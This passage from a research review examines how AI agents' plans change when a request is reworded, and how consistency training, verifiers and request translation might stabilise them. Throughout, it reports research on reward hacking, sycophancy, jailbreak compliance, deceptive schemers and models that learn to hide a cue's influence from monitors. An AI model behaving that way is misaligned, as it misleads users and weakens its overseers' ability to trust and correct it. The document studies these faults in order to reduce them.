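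Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an observer can predict an agent's steps correctly and still be wrong about its goal. Suppose a purchasing agent favors one supplier, which happens to be the cheapest. A manager who assumes the agent is minimizing costs will predict every order correctly until another supplier becomes cheaper. The manager could have found the problem earlier by testing the agent with different prices, but not by rewording the earlier orders.

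Erratic failures offer overseers only limited comfort, mainly because a deceptive schemer, the most worrying kind of agent, would be stable. In his reply on LessWrong, Sohl-Dickstein says that such an agent would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

A stable fault is easier to find if the tester knows what to look for. An agent that never checks customers' identity fails the first test for it, while one that skips the check once in a thousand runs will probably pass hundreds. But if nobody tests for the fault, the stable agent leaves every customer unprotected instead of one in a thousand. Overseers can't detect a fault from consistent behavior alone. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly submitted failing fixes for the same bug.

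### Disagreement as a warning signal

If an agent's plan depends on how a request is worded, an overseer could use this to detect errors. Before the agent acts, a program could reword the request three times and collect the resulting plans without carrying out any of them. If at least two of the three differ from the original plan on an important step, the program would alert a person.

The table shows how this would work for 1,000 cancellation requests. It assumes that the agent always makes the same decision about the identity check when it sees the same wording, and that the rewordings are like random draws from customers' own wordings. The numbers come from the binomial formula, not from an experiment.

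| Wordings that make the agent skip the check | Runs without the check | Of these, flagged | Sound runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 97 | 25 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 25 | 97 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The signal works well when the agent is usually right. When the agent is usually wrong, most alarms flag correct runs, and an agent that always skips the check never triggers an alarm. Real rewordings would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because a paraphrase of "end my plan" is likely to resemble the original and may cause the same mistake. Rewordings that accidentally change the task would add false alarms.

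Some evidence suggests that disagreement can reveal errors, but little of it concerns paraphrases. In Mehta's question-answering study, disagreement between repeated runs of the same question predicted wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence did. Pan and colleagues list large changes under paraphrase and contradictions between repeated runs as signs of failure, but test neither. They also cite a study of long conversations in which someone tries to mislead the model. In that study, sudden shifts in meaning made a later inconsistency much more likely, and a statistical model could warn before the first inconsistent answer. None of this work tests whether disagreement between an agent's plans predicts a harmful action.

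The method also requires the agent to plan without acting. This is easy for an agent that writes a full plan in advance, but one that chooses one step at a time would need a copy of its environment to try each rewording in. Four planning runs also take more time and money than one, so the comparison makes the most sense just before an irreversible action, such as deleting an account.

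## What makes agents stable under rewording?

To make an agent treat different wordings alike, a developer can change how it selects actions, what it trains on, or the wording it receives. In robot experiments, training on paraphrases worked far better than combining the robot's responses to several wordings. Rewriting the request before the agent reads it can also help, but a rewriting mistake can give the agent the wrong goal. Most of the evidence is about task success rather than plans.

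### Combining responses to several wordings

Li and colleagues compared these approaches on OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters. For the standard LIBERO tests, developers fine-tune the policy on ten instructions, one for each task, and test it on the same ten sentences. In one task, the robot has to pick up a black bowl between a plate and a small dish and put it on the plate.

OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6 percent of 250 runs with the training instructions, but in only 47.6 percent with a single paraphrase used throughout each run, starting from the same positions. A second set of runs with the training instructions gave 83.6 percent, so run-to-run variation explains little of the 38-point drop.

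In the robot experiment, replacing verbs and other words that don't identify an object lowered performance by 14.8 points, typos and odd capitalization lowered it by 28.8, and restructuring the whole sentence lowered it by 48.0. In ALFWorld-Para, new names for objects lowered performance the most. The robot experiment didn't test new object names because its paraphrases were meant to keep every reference to an object.

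One possible remedy adapts a technique used with language models, which often answer more accurately if a program samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. In Li and colleagues' version, the policy proposes an action at each step for each of several wordings of the instruction, and the robot carries out the *medoid*, the proposal with the smallest total distance to the others. Averaging the proposals could be dangerous, because if one proposal is to grasp a cup from the left and another from the right, the average sends the hand straight into it.

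| What the robot carries out at each step | Success |
|---|---|
| Action for the training instruction | 85.6% |
| Action for one paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Medoid for three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Action for the paraphrase on which the policy is most confident | 57.6% |
| Medoid of four samples for one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Medoid for three paraphrases and the training instruction | 68.8% |

Using the medoid for three paraphrases is closest to ordinary use, because users don't know the training instruction. Its gain of 5.6 points over a single paraphrase could be due to chance. Adding the training instruction to the three paraphrases helped more, but the robot would have done even better with that instruction alone. With all four instructions, the medoid came from the training instruction at only 28 percent of steps, barely more than the 25 percent expected from a random choice.

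### Why averaging leaves a shared error

Li and colleagues explain the result by splitting each action into three parts:

$$A^{(k)} = a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $a^*$ is a correct action, $b_k$ is the systematic error that wording *k* causes, and $\varepsilon_k$ is a random error that averages zero. The mean of *K* such actions, $\bar{A}$, misses $a^*$ by the mean of the systematic errors, $\bar{b}$, plus the mean of the random ones. If the random errors are independent and each has variance σ², squaring this miss and taking the expected value gives

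$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar{A}-a^*\|^2 = \|\bar{b}\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

The products of different errors drop out because each random error averages zero. The last term shrinks as *K* grows.

The first term does not necessarily shrink. Each systematic error can be written as $b_k = b + c_k$, where *b* is the part that all the paraphrases share and $c_k$ is specific to one wording. Even if the specific parts cancel out, the first term still equals $\|b\|^2$, however many paraphrases the robot uses.

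Suppose three paraphrases make a robot reach 5, 6 and 7 centimeters too far to the left. The average is 6 centimeters off, and more paraphrases of the same kind would not reduce that error. The medoid would also be off, because it must be one of the proposed actions and even the best of them misses by 5 centimeters.

The experiment fits this account. Four samples for one paraphrase differ only in their random errors, and taking their medoid raised success by 10.4 points over the policy's single most probable action. The robot still scored 27.6 points below its result with the training instruction. With the training instruction, the medoid of four samples succeeded 86.4 percent of the time, indistinguishable from the original 85.6 percent, so there was little random error to remove.

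Scoring the proposed actions, instead of taking a majority vote, can recover good actions that the vote would reject. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) describes a system that samples several actions for each of several rewordings and uses separately trained models to score every action against the user's original instruction. It picks the rewording with the highest average score and then selects an action. This still requires at least one good proposal, and the scoring models must be accurate on wordings that cause the policy to make mistakes.

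### Training on paraphrases

OpenVLA had this problem because it had seen only one sentence per task, so Li and colleagues then trained it for another 2,000 steps on the same recorded demonstrations, but replaced each instruction with one of 210 paraphrases. A control version got the same extra training with the original ten instructions. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Version of OpenVLA | Training instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | New paraphrases |
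|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Extra training on original instructions | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Extra training on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

After the policy was trained on paraphrases, switching from the training instruction to a new paraphrase raised its success by 2.0 points, which could be chance. In the control version, the same switch lowered success by 32.0 points, so the improvement came from the paraphrases and not from extra training in general. Repeating both kinds of training with a different random seed gave drops of 2.0 and 36.8 points. The new paraphrases were more conversational than those in the training pool, so the policy hadn't just memorized 210 sentences. Typos, which were not in its training data, also lowered its success by less (6.8 points instead of 28.8).

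Training takes about an hour and adds no computation to each step. Combining four wordings took about three times as long as using one in a timing test on the related policy OpenVLA-OFT.

In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit for a robot policy with only 0.9 billion parameters. They expanded 40 instructions into 800 paraphrases, including new names for objects, such as "cooktop" for a stove. Without these paraphrases, success on reworded instructions was 12.3 points lower, while results for the six other kinds of disturbance, such as changes in lighting and camera angle, stayed the same. The paraphrases therefore made the policy more robust only to changes in wording.

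A robot can succeed equally often under different wordings and still move differently. Li and colleagues also measured how far apart the policy's proposed actions were under different wordings. Training on paraphrases lowered this distance by about a quarter, from 0.281 to 0.204, even though it removed nearly all of the loss in success. The two figures come from different runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the policy learned to reach the goal under each wording without learning to follow the same path. This hardly matters when the task involves a bowl on a table, but a support agent whose steps varied with the wording could skip its identity check.

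Li and colleagues also added a consistency loss, which penalizes any difference between the policy's action probabilities for a paraphrase and for the training instruction. Success on paraphrases was 81.6 percent with the penalty and 83.6 percent with paraphrase training alone, so the penalty gave no measurable gain. Training on paraphrases had already brought the two sets of probabilities close together.

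These results may not apply to agents built on large language models, whose training already includes many phrasings of the same request. OpenVLA's training was unusually narrow, so paraphrases could help it more.

### Does the policy still read its instruction?

A policy that ignores its instruction will pass any test that uses only paraphrases. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the policy the instruction for a different task while leaving the scene and the success check unchanged. If the robot still completes the original task, it didn't need the instruction. The policy has seen the wrong instruction before, unlike an empty one, so unfamiliar input can't explain a failure.

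They summarize the result as

$$\text{language share} = \frac{\text{success with correct instruction} - \text{success with wrong instruction}}{\text{success with correct instruction}}$$

After training on paraphrases, OpenVLA was stable under rewording and still depended on its instruction. When given the wrong instruction, it succeeded in 2.4 percent of runs before this training and 2.8 percent after, and its language share was 97 percent both times.

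On tasks where the robot puts a named item in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.0 percent of runs with the correct instruction and 96.4 percent with the wrong one. Paraphrases barely affected it on these tasks, but that doesn't show how well it understands the paraphrases.

The wrong-instruction test can show that a policy distinguishes ten tasks, but not that it responds to smaller changes. Some evidence about smaller changes comes from the paraphrases that a researcher judged to have changed the task. A policy that follows one of these should fail the original task more often. The control version lost 40.2 points on these paraphrases and 25.9 on the rest. The version trained on paraphrases lost only 1.9 points on them and gained 4.9 on the rest.

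This could be over-invariance, or the researcher may have been too strict, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. Over-invariance is plausible because the paraphrases in this comparison were also in the training pool, paired with the movements for the original task. Any paraphrase that changes the task then trains the policy to ignore a relevant difference. Developers who train on paraphrases from a language model should therefore check a sample by hand, especially if a small difference in wording could change what the agent deletes or whom it pays.

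### Rewarding consistency

Unlike training on paraphrases, a reward for consistency doesn't require a correct action for each example, because it only compares the agent's runs with one another. Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned agents to lower Recursive Semantic Divergence, the expected disagreement between two runs from the same state. Their training method generates several attempts at a task and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

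One study tested Qwen models on ToolSandbox and τ²-Bench and measured how much the agents' progress varied over eight runs of each task. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. On ToolSandbox, for example, it fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 0.38 to 0.28 for one with 7 billion.

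The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench, where variation rose from 0.78 to 0.89. In one task, the agent's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354. The runs became more alike, mostly because more of them failed, but the coefficient of variation doubled because the average fell by a larger proportion than the standard deviation.

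Because variation here is the standard deviation divided by the average, an agent can look more consistent when it has only become more successful. On τ²-Bench, the smaller model's variation fell from 1.32 to 0.91 while its average progress score rose from 0.200 to 0.274. With an unchanged standard deviation, the higher average alone would have lowered the variation to about 0.96. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over tasks, but it suggests that little of the improvement came from steadier behavior.

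Abichandani and colleagues also compared the larger model's outputs turn by turn, which is closer to measuring plans. Disagreement between runs fell by 52.8 percent on ToolSandbox but didn't fall on τ²-Bench (0.873 before training and 0.875 after). Each benchmark had only eight test tasks, so neither result is precise.

This reward targets repeatability rather than stability under rewording, because both runs start from the same conversation. An agent could get the best possible score by following one plan for each wording, however much those plans differed, or by always failing in the same way. Abichandani and colleagues suggest that training generally avoided consistent failure because it started from agents that already made some progress. In their one test of adding a reward for progress, the extra reward made the agent both less consistent and less successful. They suspect that the agent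 made most of its progress in the last few turns, which left the earlier turns with almost no reward.

A training reward can target stability under rewording by comparing runs that start from different paraphrases of the same request. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does this for systems that look up documents before answering a question. The model answers several paraphrases of each question several times, and each answer earns a reward for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. The reward can also include accuracy if the correct answer is known. For an agent, the comparison would have to cover its actions as well as its final message.

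### Rewarding valid plans

A third kind of reward depends only on whether a plan works. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on planning problems from ten domains. In the version with a verifier, the model wrote several plans for each problem, and the plan-checking program VAL scored them. A valid plan that reached the goal earned 1 point, a well-formed plan that fell short of it earned 0.1, and a plan with an impossible action lost 0.1.

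Sensitivity to names and format was tested in separate versions trained by imitating example plans. The table shows the percentage of valid plans on new problems across the ten domains and within two of them.

| Version | All ten domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, standard format | 82.9 | 90 | 98 |
| Imitation, names replaced | 71.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitation, compact format | 72.2 | 4 | 99 |
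| Verifier reward, compact format | 78.1 | 92 | 98 |

The compact format only leaves out time stamps, brackets and an end marker, so it shouldn't make planning harder. The verifier reward recovered more than half of the performance lost to this change. A plan earns the same reward no matter how closely it resembles an example, so the reward does less to make the model depend on the details of the text.

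Belcamino and colleagues never trained the verifier version on renamed problems, so their study doesn't show whether the verifier also reduces dependence on names. The 11.5-point drop after renaming was measured in a model that learned by imitation. That model also got new names for every problem, so it couldn't use the names' ordinary meanings or learn new ones. Results for single domains need caution too, because success on Blocksworld in the standard format went from 96 to 50 to 90 percent over three rounds of training, with no change in names or format.

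*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) offers some evidence that solver feedback helps agents handle renamed problems. It reports a large gain on Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of Blocksworld, and concludes that its method doesn't simply rely on familiar words. But a better planner may improve on both renamed and ordinary problems, so the gain doesn't show that the gap between them shrank.

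A verifier checks whether plans are valid, not whether they stay the same across rewordings or repeated runs, so it makes an agent more stable only when the unstable plans are also invalid. If an agent has two valid plans and chooses between them based on the wording, both get a full score. This is harmless as long as the verifier includes every rule. If it lacks the rule that the agent must check the customer's identity, a plan that skips the check also gets a full score.

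### Matching the user's words to objects

Some methods change the words an agent receives without changing the agent. Kim and colleagues found that their household agents often left a visible book where it was when the instruction called it a novel. They wrote a small program, BINDIntent, that replaces the user's word with a label from the agent's environment.

The program first finds the names of objects in the instruction. As the agent explores, the program compares each name's embedding with those of the labels the agent has seen so far. For example, "novel" is close to "book" and far from "mug". Once the program selects "book", the agent gets an instruction to find a book.

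The difficulty is deciding when to settle, because an unopened drawer could still hold a better match. The program estimates the probability *p* that an object it hasn't seen would match the word less well than the best match so far. If *k* containers are still unexplored, the probability that none of them holds a better match is

$$P = p^k$$

When *p* is 0.9, *P* is 0.35 with ten unexplored containers and 0.81 with two. The chance that the program has settled by a given step equals the highest value *P* has reached by that step. The program accepts only exact matches at first and gradually allows looser ones.

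BINDIntent raised the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent's success rate on paraphrased instructions from 61.8 to 77.4 percent. The table compares it with two simpler methods on the same agent.

| Method | Object names kept | Synonym for name | All paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 89.2% | 12.1% | 61.8% |
| Use the closest label at once | 62.5% | 41.9% | 54.1% |
| Ask the agent's own model at each step | 86.7% | 23.9% | 65.3% |
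| BINDIntent | 88.9% | 57.6% | 77.4% |

Immediately replacing names in the instruction with the closest label in view helped with synonyms but made the agent worse overall, because it also replaced correct names before the agent had looked around. Asking the model helped the larger specialized agents a little and made the smaller ones worse.

BINDIntent takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step and needs no retraining, so a developer could add it to an existing agent. However, the three general-purpose models with at least 14 billion parameters, which already handled the original names well, lost 2.8 to 4.2 points on instructions that kept those names. In the simulated science laboratory, BINDIntent raised the overall scores of four agents by only 2.1 to 3.4 points. It also doesn't address questions and hints, which are difficult for reasons other than an object's name.

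These figures are success rates, and Kim and colleagues didn't compare the plans. The method should make plans more alike, because after the replacement the agent reads nearly the same instruction whichever name the user chose.

### Translating requests into a fixed form

A developer can also translate the whole request into a standard form, the remedy that Kahneman and Tversky suggested for human choices. The agent then receives the same input for every wording with the same translation, but it can only be as reliable as the translation.

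The simplest version keeps a list of accepted instructions and uses the one closest to the new instruction. Li and colleagues tested this, measuring closeness by the number of shared three-letter sequences. The method matched 95.5 percent of their paraphrases to the right training instruction, but only 75.7 percent of the restructured sentences about bowls, where the tasks differ only in the bowl's position.

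A wrong match is worse than an awkward paraphrase because it gives the robot a clear instruction for a different task. If OpenVLA succeeded 85.6 percent of the time after a right match and 2.4 percent after a wrong one, it would succeed about 65 percent of the time on restructured sentences (0.757 × 85.6 + 0.243 × 2.4). This is much better than the 38 percent it managed on those sentences without matching, but below the 79 percent it reached after training on paraphrases. The 65 percent is only an estimate, because Li and colleagues didn't run the robot with matched instructions. The method also fails when a user wants something that isn't on the list.

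*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) describes a more flexible form for personal assistants, which divides a request into fields such as who, what, when and where. The "what" and "where" fields select a stored plan, and the others fill in the details. "Check email from Alice" and "check email from Bob" therefore use the same plan with different names.

Basu distinguishes the accuracy of such a translation, which is the probability that a request gets the right label, from its consistency, which is the probability that two requests with the same intent get the same label.

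For reusing stored plans, it matters more that labels are consistent than that they are correct, because a wrong label can still always lead to the same stored plan. For safety, a consistently wrong label is worse than an inconsistent one. If an agent labeled every request to read email as a request to send it, the agent would be perfectly stable under rewording but would send messages nobody asked for.

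A small classifier with eight examples per category correctly labeled 91.1 percent of requests in a test with eight categories. It correctly labeled only 55.3 percent of requests collected from real assistants and smart devices, which had 20 categories. Doubling the number of examples raised this to 62.6 percent.

Broad categories can also hide relevant differences. In the larger test, finding a recipe, getting directions and recommending a film all count as web searches, although a good assistant would handle them differently. An agent that used one stored plan for all three would be over-invariant. Basu's system passes requests to a more capable model when the classifier isn't confident. This reduces the risk of wrong labels, but a correct label can still cover requests that need different plans.

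### Handing the request to a symbolic planner

A language model can also translate the request into PDDL, the formal language for planning problems, so that a classical planner can find the plan. Since renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, any sensitivity to wording must come from the translation.

This design could protect the identity check. The developer writes the rules once, in the domain file, and makes a verified identity a precondition for canceling a subscription. The customer's words affect only the problem file, which contains the goal and the starting facts, so neither "cancel my subscription" nor "end my plan" can remove the precondition. But if a customer claims to have been verified already and the model lists this as a starting fact, the planner will leave the check out. The company's own software should therefore supply that fact.

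Translations are often well formed but wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that more than 96 percent of PDDL translations are syntactically valid, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent have the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. Accuracy varies by task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), leading models usually translated informal goals for testing video games correctly, but they still made subtle errors, partly because the goals were ambiguous.

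A planner catches some of these errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects, inconsistent descriptions of facts and missing starting facts, which can make a problem invalid or impossible to solve. But a planner can't detect when a solvable problem differs from the one the user meant. If an employee asks to move last year's reports to the archive and the translated goal only requires the archive to contain them, the planner will produce a valid plan that leaves the originals on the shared drive.

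A second language model may not catch the mistake either. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a model that checked PDDL domain files for errors of meaning was right 55 percent of the time, close to guessing. Current models may do better, but a developer would need to test one before relying on it.

Translating requests into goals makes disagreements easier to find, because goals are much shorter than complete runs. A program can translate several paraphrases of a request and compare the resulting goals. If the goals differ, the agent can ask the user which one is right. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, such questions reduce errors of meaning but don't eliminate them. Like the medoid, this comparison misses any error that appears in every translation.

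*EvoPlan* keeps the language model as the planner, which avoids translating the request. The model proposes a plan, a program checks it against the formal rules, and the model repairs whatever the program rejects. This works even on Blocksworld problems with misleading or random names, where language models that planned without such checks solved none. The final plan may still differ when the names change, and the program enforces only the rules in the domain file.

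## Does consistency training teach agents what to ignore?

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to a reference version of that prompt, using the model's own response as the target. It makes models much less sensitive to the kinds of added text used in training, but little evidence shows that it teaches them to recognize when such text matters. Nearly all of this research concerns single answers, not plans or success at longer tasks.

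### Training a model to match itself

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to two problems. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Jailbreaks are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's refusal. Models that fail in these ways often respond well when the user's mistaken view or the jailbreak text is removed.

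Training starts from a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The developer samples the model's response and saves it, then adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user prefers answer A when A is wrong. The developer then trains the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue. If *x* is the clean prompt, *x′* the altered one and *y* the saved response, the loss is

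$$\mathcal{L}_{out}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before training and θ for the parameters that training adjusts. The loss is small when the model is likely to give *y* despite the cue. It covers every token of the response, including any reasoning before the answer.

For a support agent, *x* could be "cancel my subscription", *x′* "end my plan", and *y* a reply asking for the email address on the account. Nobody has to write the right response, but the method assumes that the agent already responds well to *x*.

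A second version matches activations, the numbers that the layers of the network compute as the model reads the prompt. Its loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{act}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(l,t)\in S} \big\| h_{\theta,l,t}(x') - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x) \big\|^2$$

Here *h* is the activation at layer *l* and token *t*. The set *S* includes every layer, but only the tokens in the ending that prompts *x* and *x′* share. If the cue comes before a question, for example, the shared ending includes the whole question. This version trains the model's activations on the prompt and uses no response.

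Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work by copying the activations from a clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed the altered prompt. The model then resisted the wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

In both versions, the target has to come from the model being trained. Otherwise the model also learns the source's other traits, such as weaker knowledge or an outdated policy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. Training on its own responses lowered the score only to 89.1 percent. Responses from a more recent model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did less damage. In the jailbreak experiment, they left Gemini 2.5 Flash more willing to answer harmless requests than its own responses did.

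### What the training achieves

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. Irpan and colleagues trained separate copies of the model against sycophancy (the first two columns of results) and jailbreaks (the last two).

| Training | Resists a wrong suggestion | MMLU score | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 57.5 | 93.8 |
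| Matching outputs | 89.2 | 89.1 | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Matching activations | 86.7 | 87.8 | 38.1 | 88.3 |

Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. Gemma 3 27B improved more, from 67.8 percent to about 80 percent with either version of the training. Training the model to match outputs worked far better against jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

These harmless requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the loss in ordinary use would be smaller, but the loss still resembles over-invariance. Every training example was a harmful request whose framing the model should ignore, so the model never saw a case where the surrounding text made a request acceptable. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples to reduce the problem, and warn that consistency training could teach models to ignore too much.

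In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared four places to enforce consistency: the outputs, the activations passed between layers, the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block (MLP), and the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Matching attention patterns worked best against sycophancy. Averaged over five models, it reduced the effect of a wrong suggestion to about 2 percent of its original size on cues not used in training.

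The ranking of the methods changed when the fault developed over a conversation. In one test, a user rejected the model's answers for up to 20 turns, and a second model rated how frustrated the replies sounded. Matching outputs brought the rating close to zero, while all three internal methods made the model worse than before training. Gautam and colleagues explain that internal matching covers the tokens shared by two prompts, but this fault appears in the responses. An agent's plan also develops through what it writes and does after reading the request, so matching outputs seems the better starting point.

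Training against one fault can worsen another. After output training, Gemma 3 27B's average frustration score on mathematics puzzles fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but it complied with 87 percent of jailbreaks, up from 49 percent. It had apparently learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Results also vary between studies. Training the same model directly against jailbreaks left its compliance rate at 51 percent, whereas Irpan and colleagues lowered the rate from 76 to 11 percent on harmful requests from the same collection.

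### Training on the model's current responses

A fixed set of saved responses can teach a model to copy their surface features. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, avoid this by having the model respond to the altered prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, π with subscript *T*, reads the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. The difference at token *t* is

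$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A positive value means the model is more likely to write the token when it sees the cue than the frozen copy is without it. Training reduces the average difference.

Across three models, the models followed users' wrong suggestions 15.4 percent of the time before training, 11.2 percent after training on saved responses and 8.1 percent after training with the new method. Training gpt-oss-20b against sycophancy with saved responses lowered its scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the new method lowered them by at most about 7 points.

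Training on current behavior could suit agents because it would cover the situations they reach. A saved run contains only the situations that the agent reached with the clean prompt, so it doesn't show what to do next if the agent takes a different first step. Han and colleagues tested this approach only on single responses.

### Does the model learn which cues matter?

Most tests of consistency training use only cues that point to a wrong answer, so a model can pass them by ignoring every cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested cues that point to the right answer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions with four methods, which matched outputs, activations, attention patterns, or the rate at which the model chose the suggested answer.

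The clearest test used questions that a model got wrong without a cue, and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of the questions. Afterwards, they followed both far less often. Depending on the training method, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, so correct suggestions lost at least about as much influence as wrong ones.

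A model would do well to discount suggestions like "I believe the answer is B", which give no reason for the answer and were wrong 80 percent of the time in training. But learning to discount them is a concern when similar wording is sometimes relevant. A support agent that learns to ignore remarks about where the customer is writing from might also ignore a remark that the account belongs to somebody else.

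The models' resistance also depended on where the cue appeared. Training placed every cue before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, matching activations or attention reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. Output training with cues in several positions helped when the cue came at the end, but halved the benefit for Llama when the cue came first.

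The training doesn't seem to remove the mechanism behind the fault either. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads, small components of the network, that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they take without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12 percent for random heads in the same layers.

An obvious remedy is to use targets that depend on whether the suggestion is right. When Gupta and colleagues tried this with output matching, the models kept more of their response to correct suggestions, but they also resisted wrong ones less. Other training methods look more promising:

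- *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with cues that support right and wrong answers equally often, so following them is not a reliable way to earn a reward. A 4-billion-parameter model became more accurate when cues were misleading and stayed accurate when they were right. This shows that resisting bad cues need not cost accuracy, but not that the model can tell good cues from bad ones.
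- *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) states how reliable each source is and trains the model to accept a claim only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Training on preferred and rejected responses taught this rule, while imitating good responses did not. It remains to be seen whether the model can judge reliability in ordinary text, where nobody states it as a number.

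Both methods need information that basic consistency training does not need: the correct answer for one, and how reliable the source is for the other.

### Can it make existing faults worse?

If a model behaves badly on the clean prompt, consistency training can spread that behavior to reworded versions. Suppose a support agent checks identity 60 percent of the time for "cancel my subscription" and 90 percent of the time for "end my plan". If the developer uses the first wording as the reference, training pushes the second rate down toward 60 percent, making the agent less safe even though it is more stable.

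Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this risk on 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Some engaged in reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly more generally. The table shows the average change in the rate of bad behavior, in percentage points, for the two methods described above.

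| Fault | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy after training to match outputs could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs. When training matched activations instead, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that are easily disrupted and strengthens those that persist when the prompt changes. They found that the responses of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to different prompts. Some of the improvement also came from training on the model's own responses, which reduced reward hacking in 70 percent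 of runs even without a consistency method.

The increase in sycophancy seems to conflict with the results of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the saved responses were often sycophantic too, whereas Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered clean prompts well. This may not fully explain the difference, because the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's published example asks only for a calculation and offers no opinion to agree with. Across their methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in ordinary Llama models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. They did not test models that deceive their overseers, but they expect such deception to be a persistent fault.

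Developers can reduce the risk by choosing better targets. In their jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts whose clean versions the model refused. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a bonus for consistency only when both answers are correct, so a model earns no bonus for repeating a mistake. That study concerns reasoning about images and text, but developers could similarly give an agent a bonus only when both runs follow the rules.

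The reference prompt can also include a reminder that the agent won't receive later. Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact, such as that small children shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to give the copy's warning without seeing the fact. A developer could try this with an instruction to check every customer's identity.

### Can it teach a model to hide a cue's influence?

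A response to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, because the cue wasn't there. Training a model to match that response therefore penalizes it for writing "the user suggested B, but...", even if it then rejects B. The model could learn to stop mentioning the suggestion while still following it, which would make its written reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring the model.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, propose comparing only how often a chosen behavior occurs. For each question, they sample 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it, and a program marks whether each response gives the suggested answer. If *p* is the share that does so with the cue and $p_{ref}$ the share without it, each response *i* to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

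$$r_i = -(p - p_{ref})(T_i - p)$$

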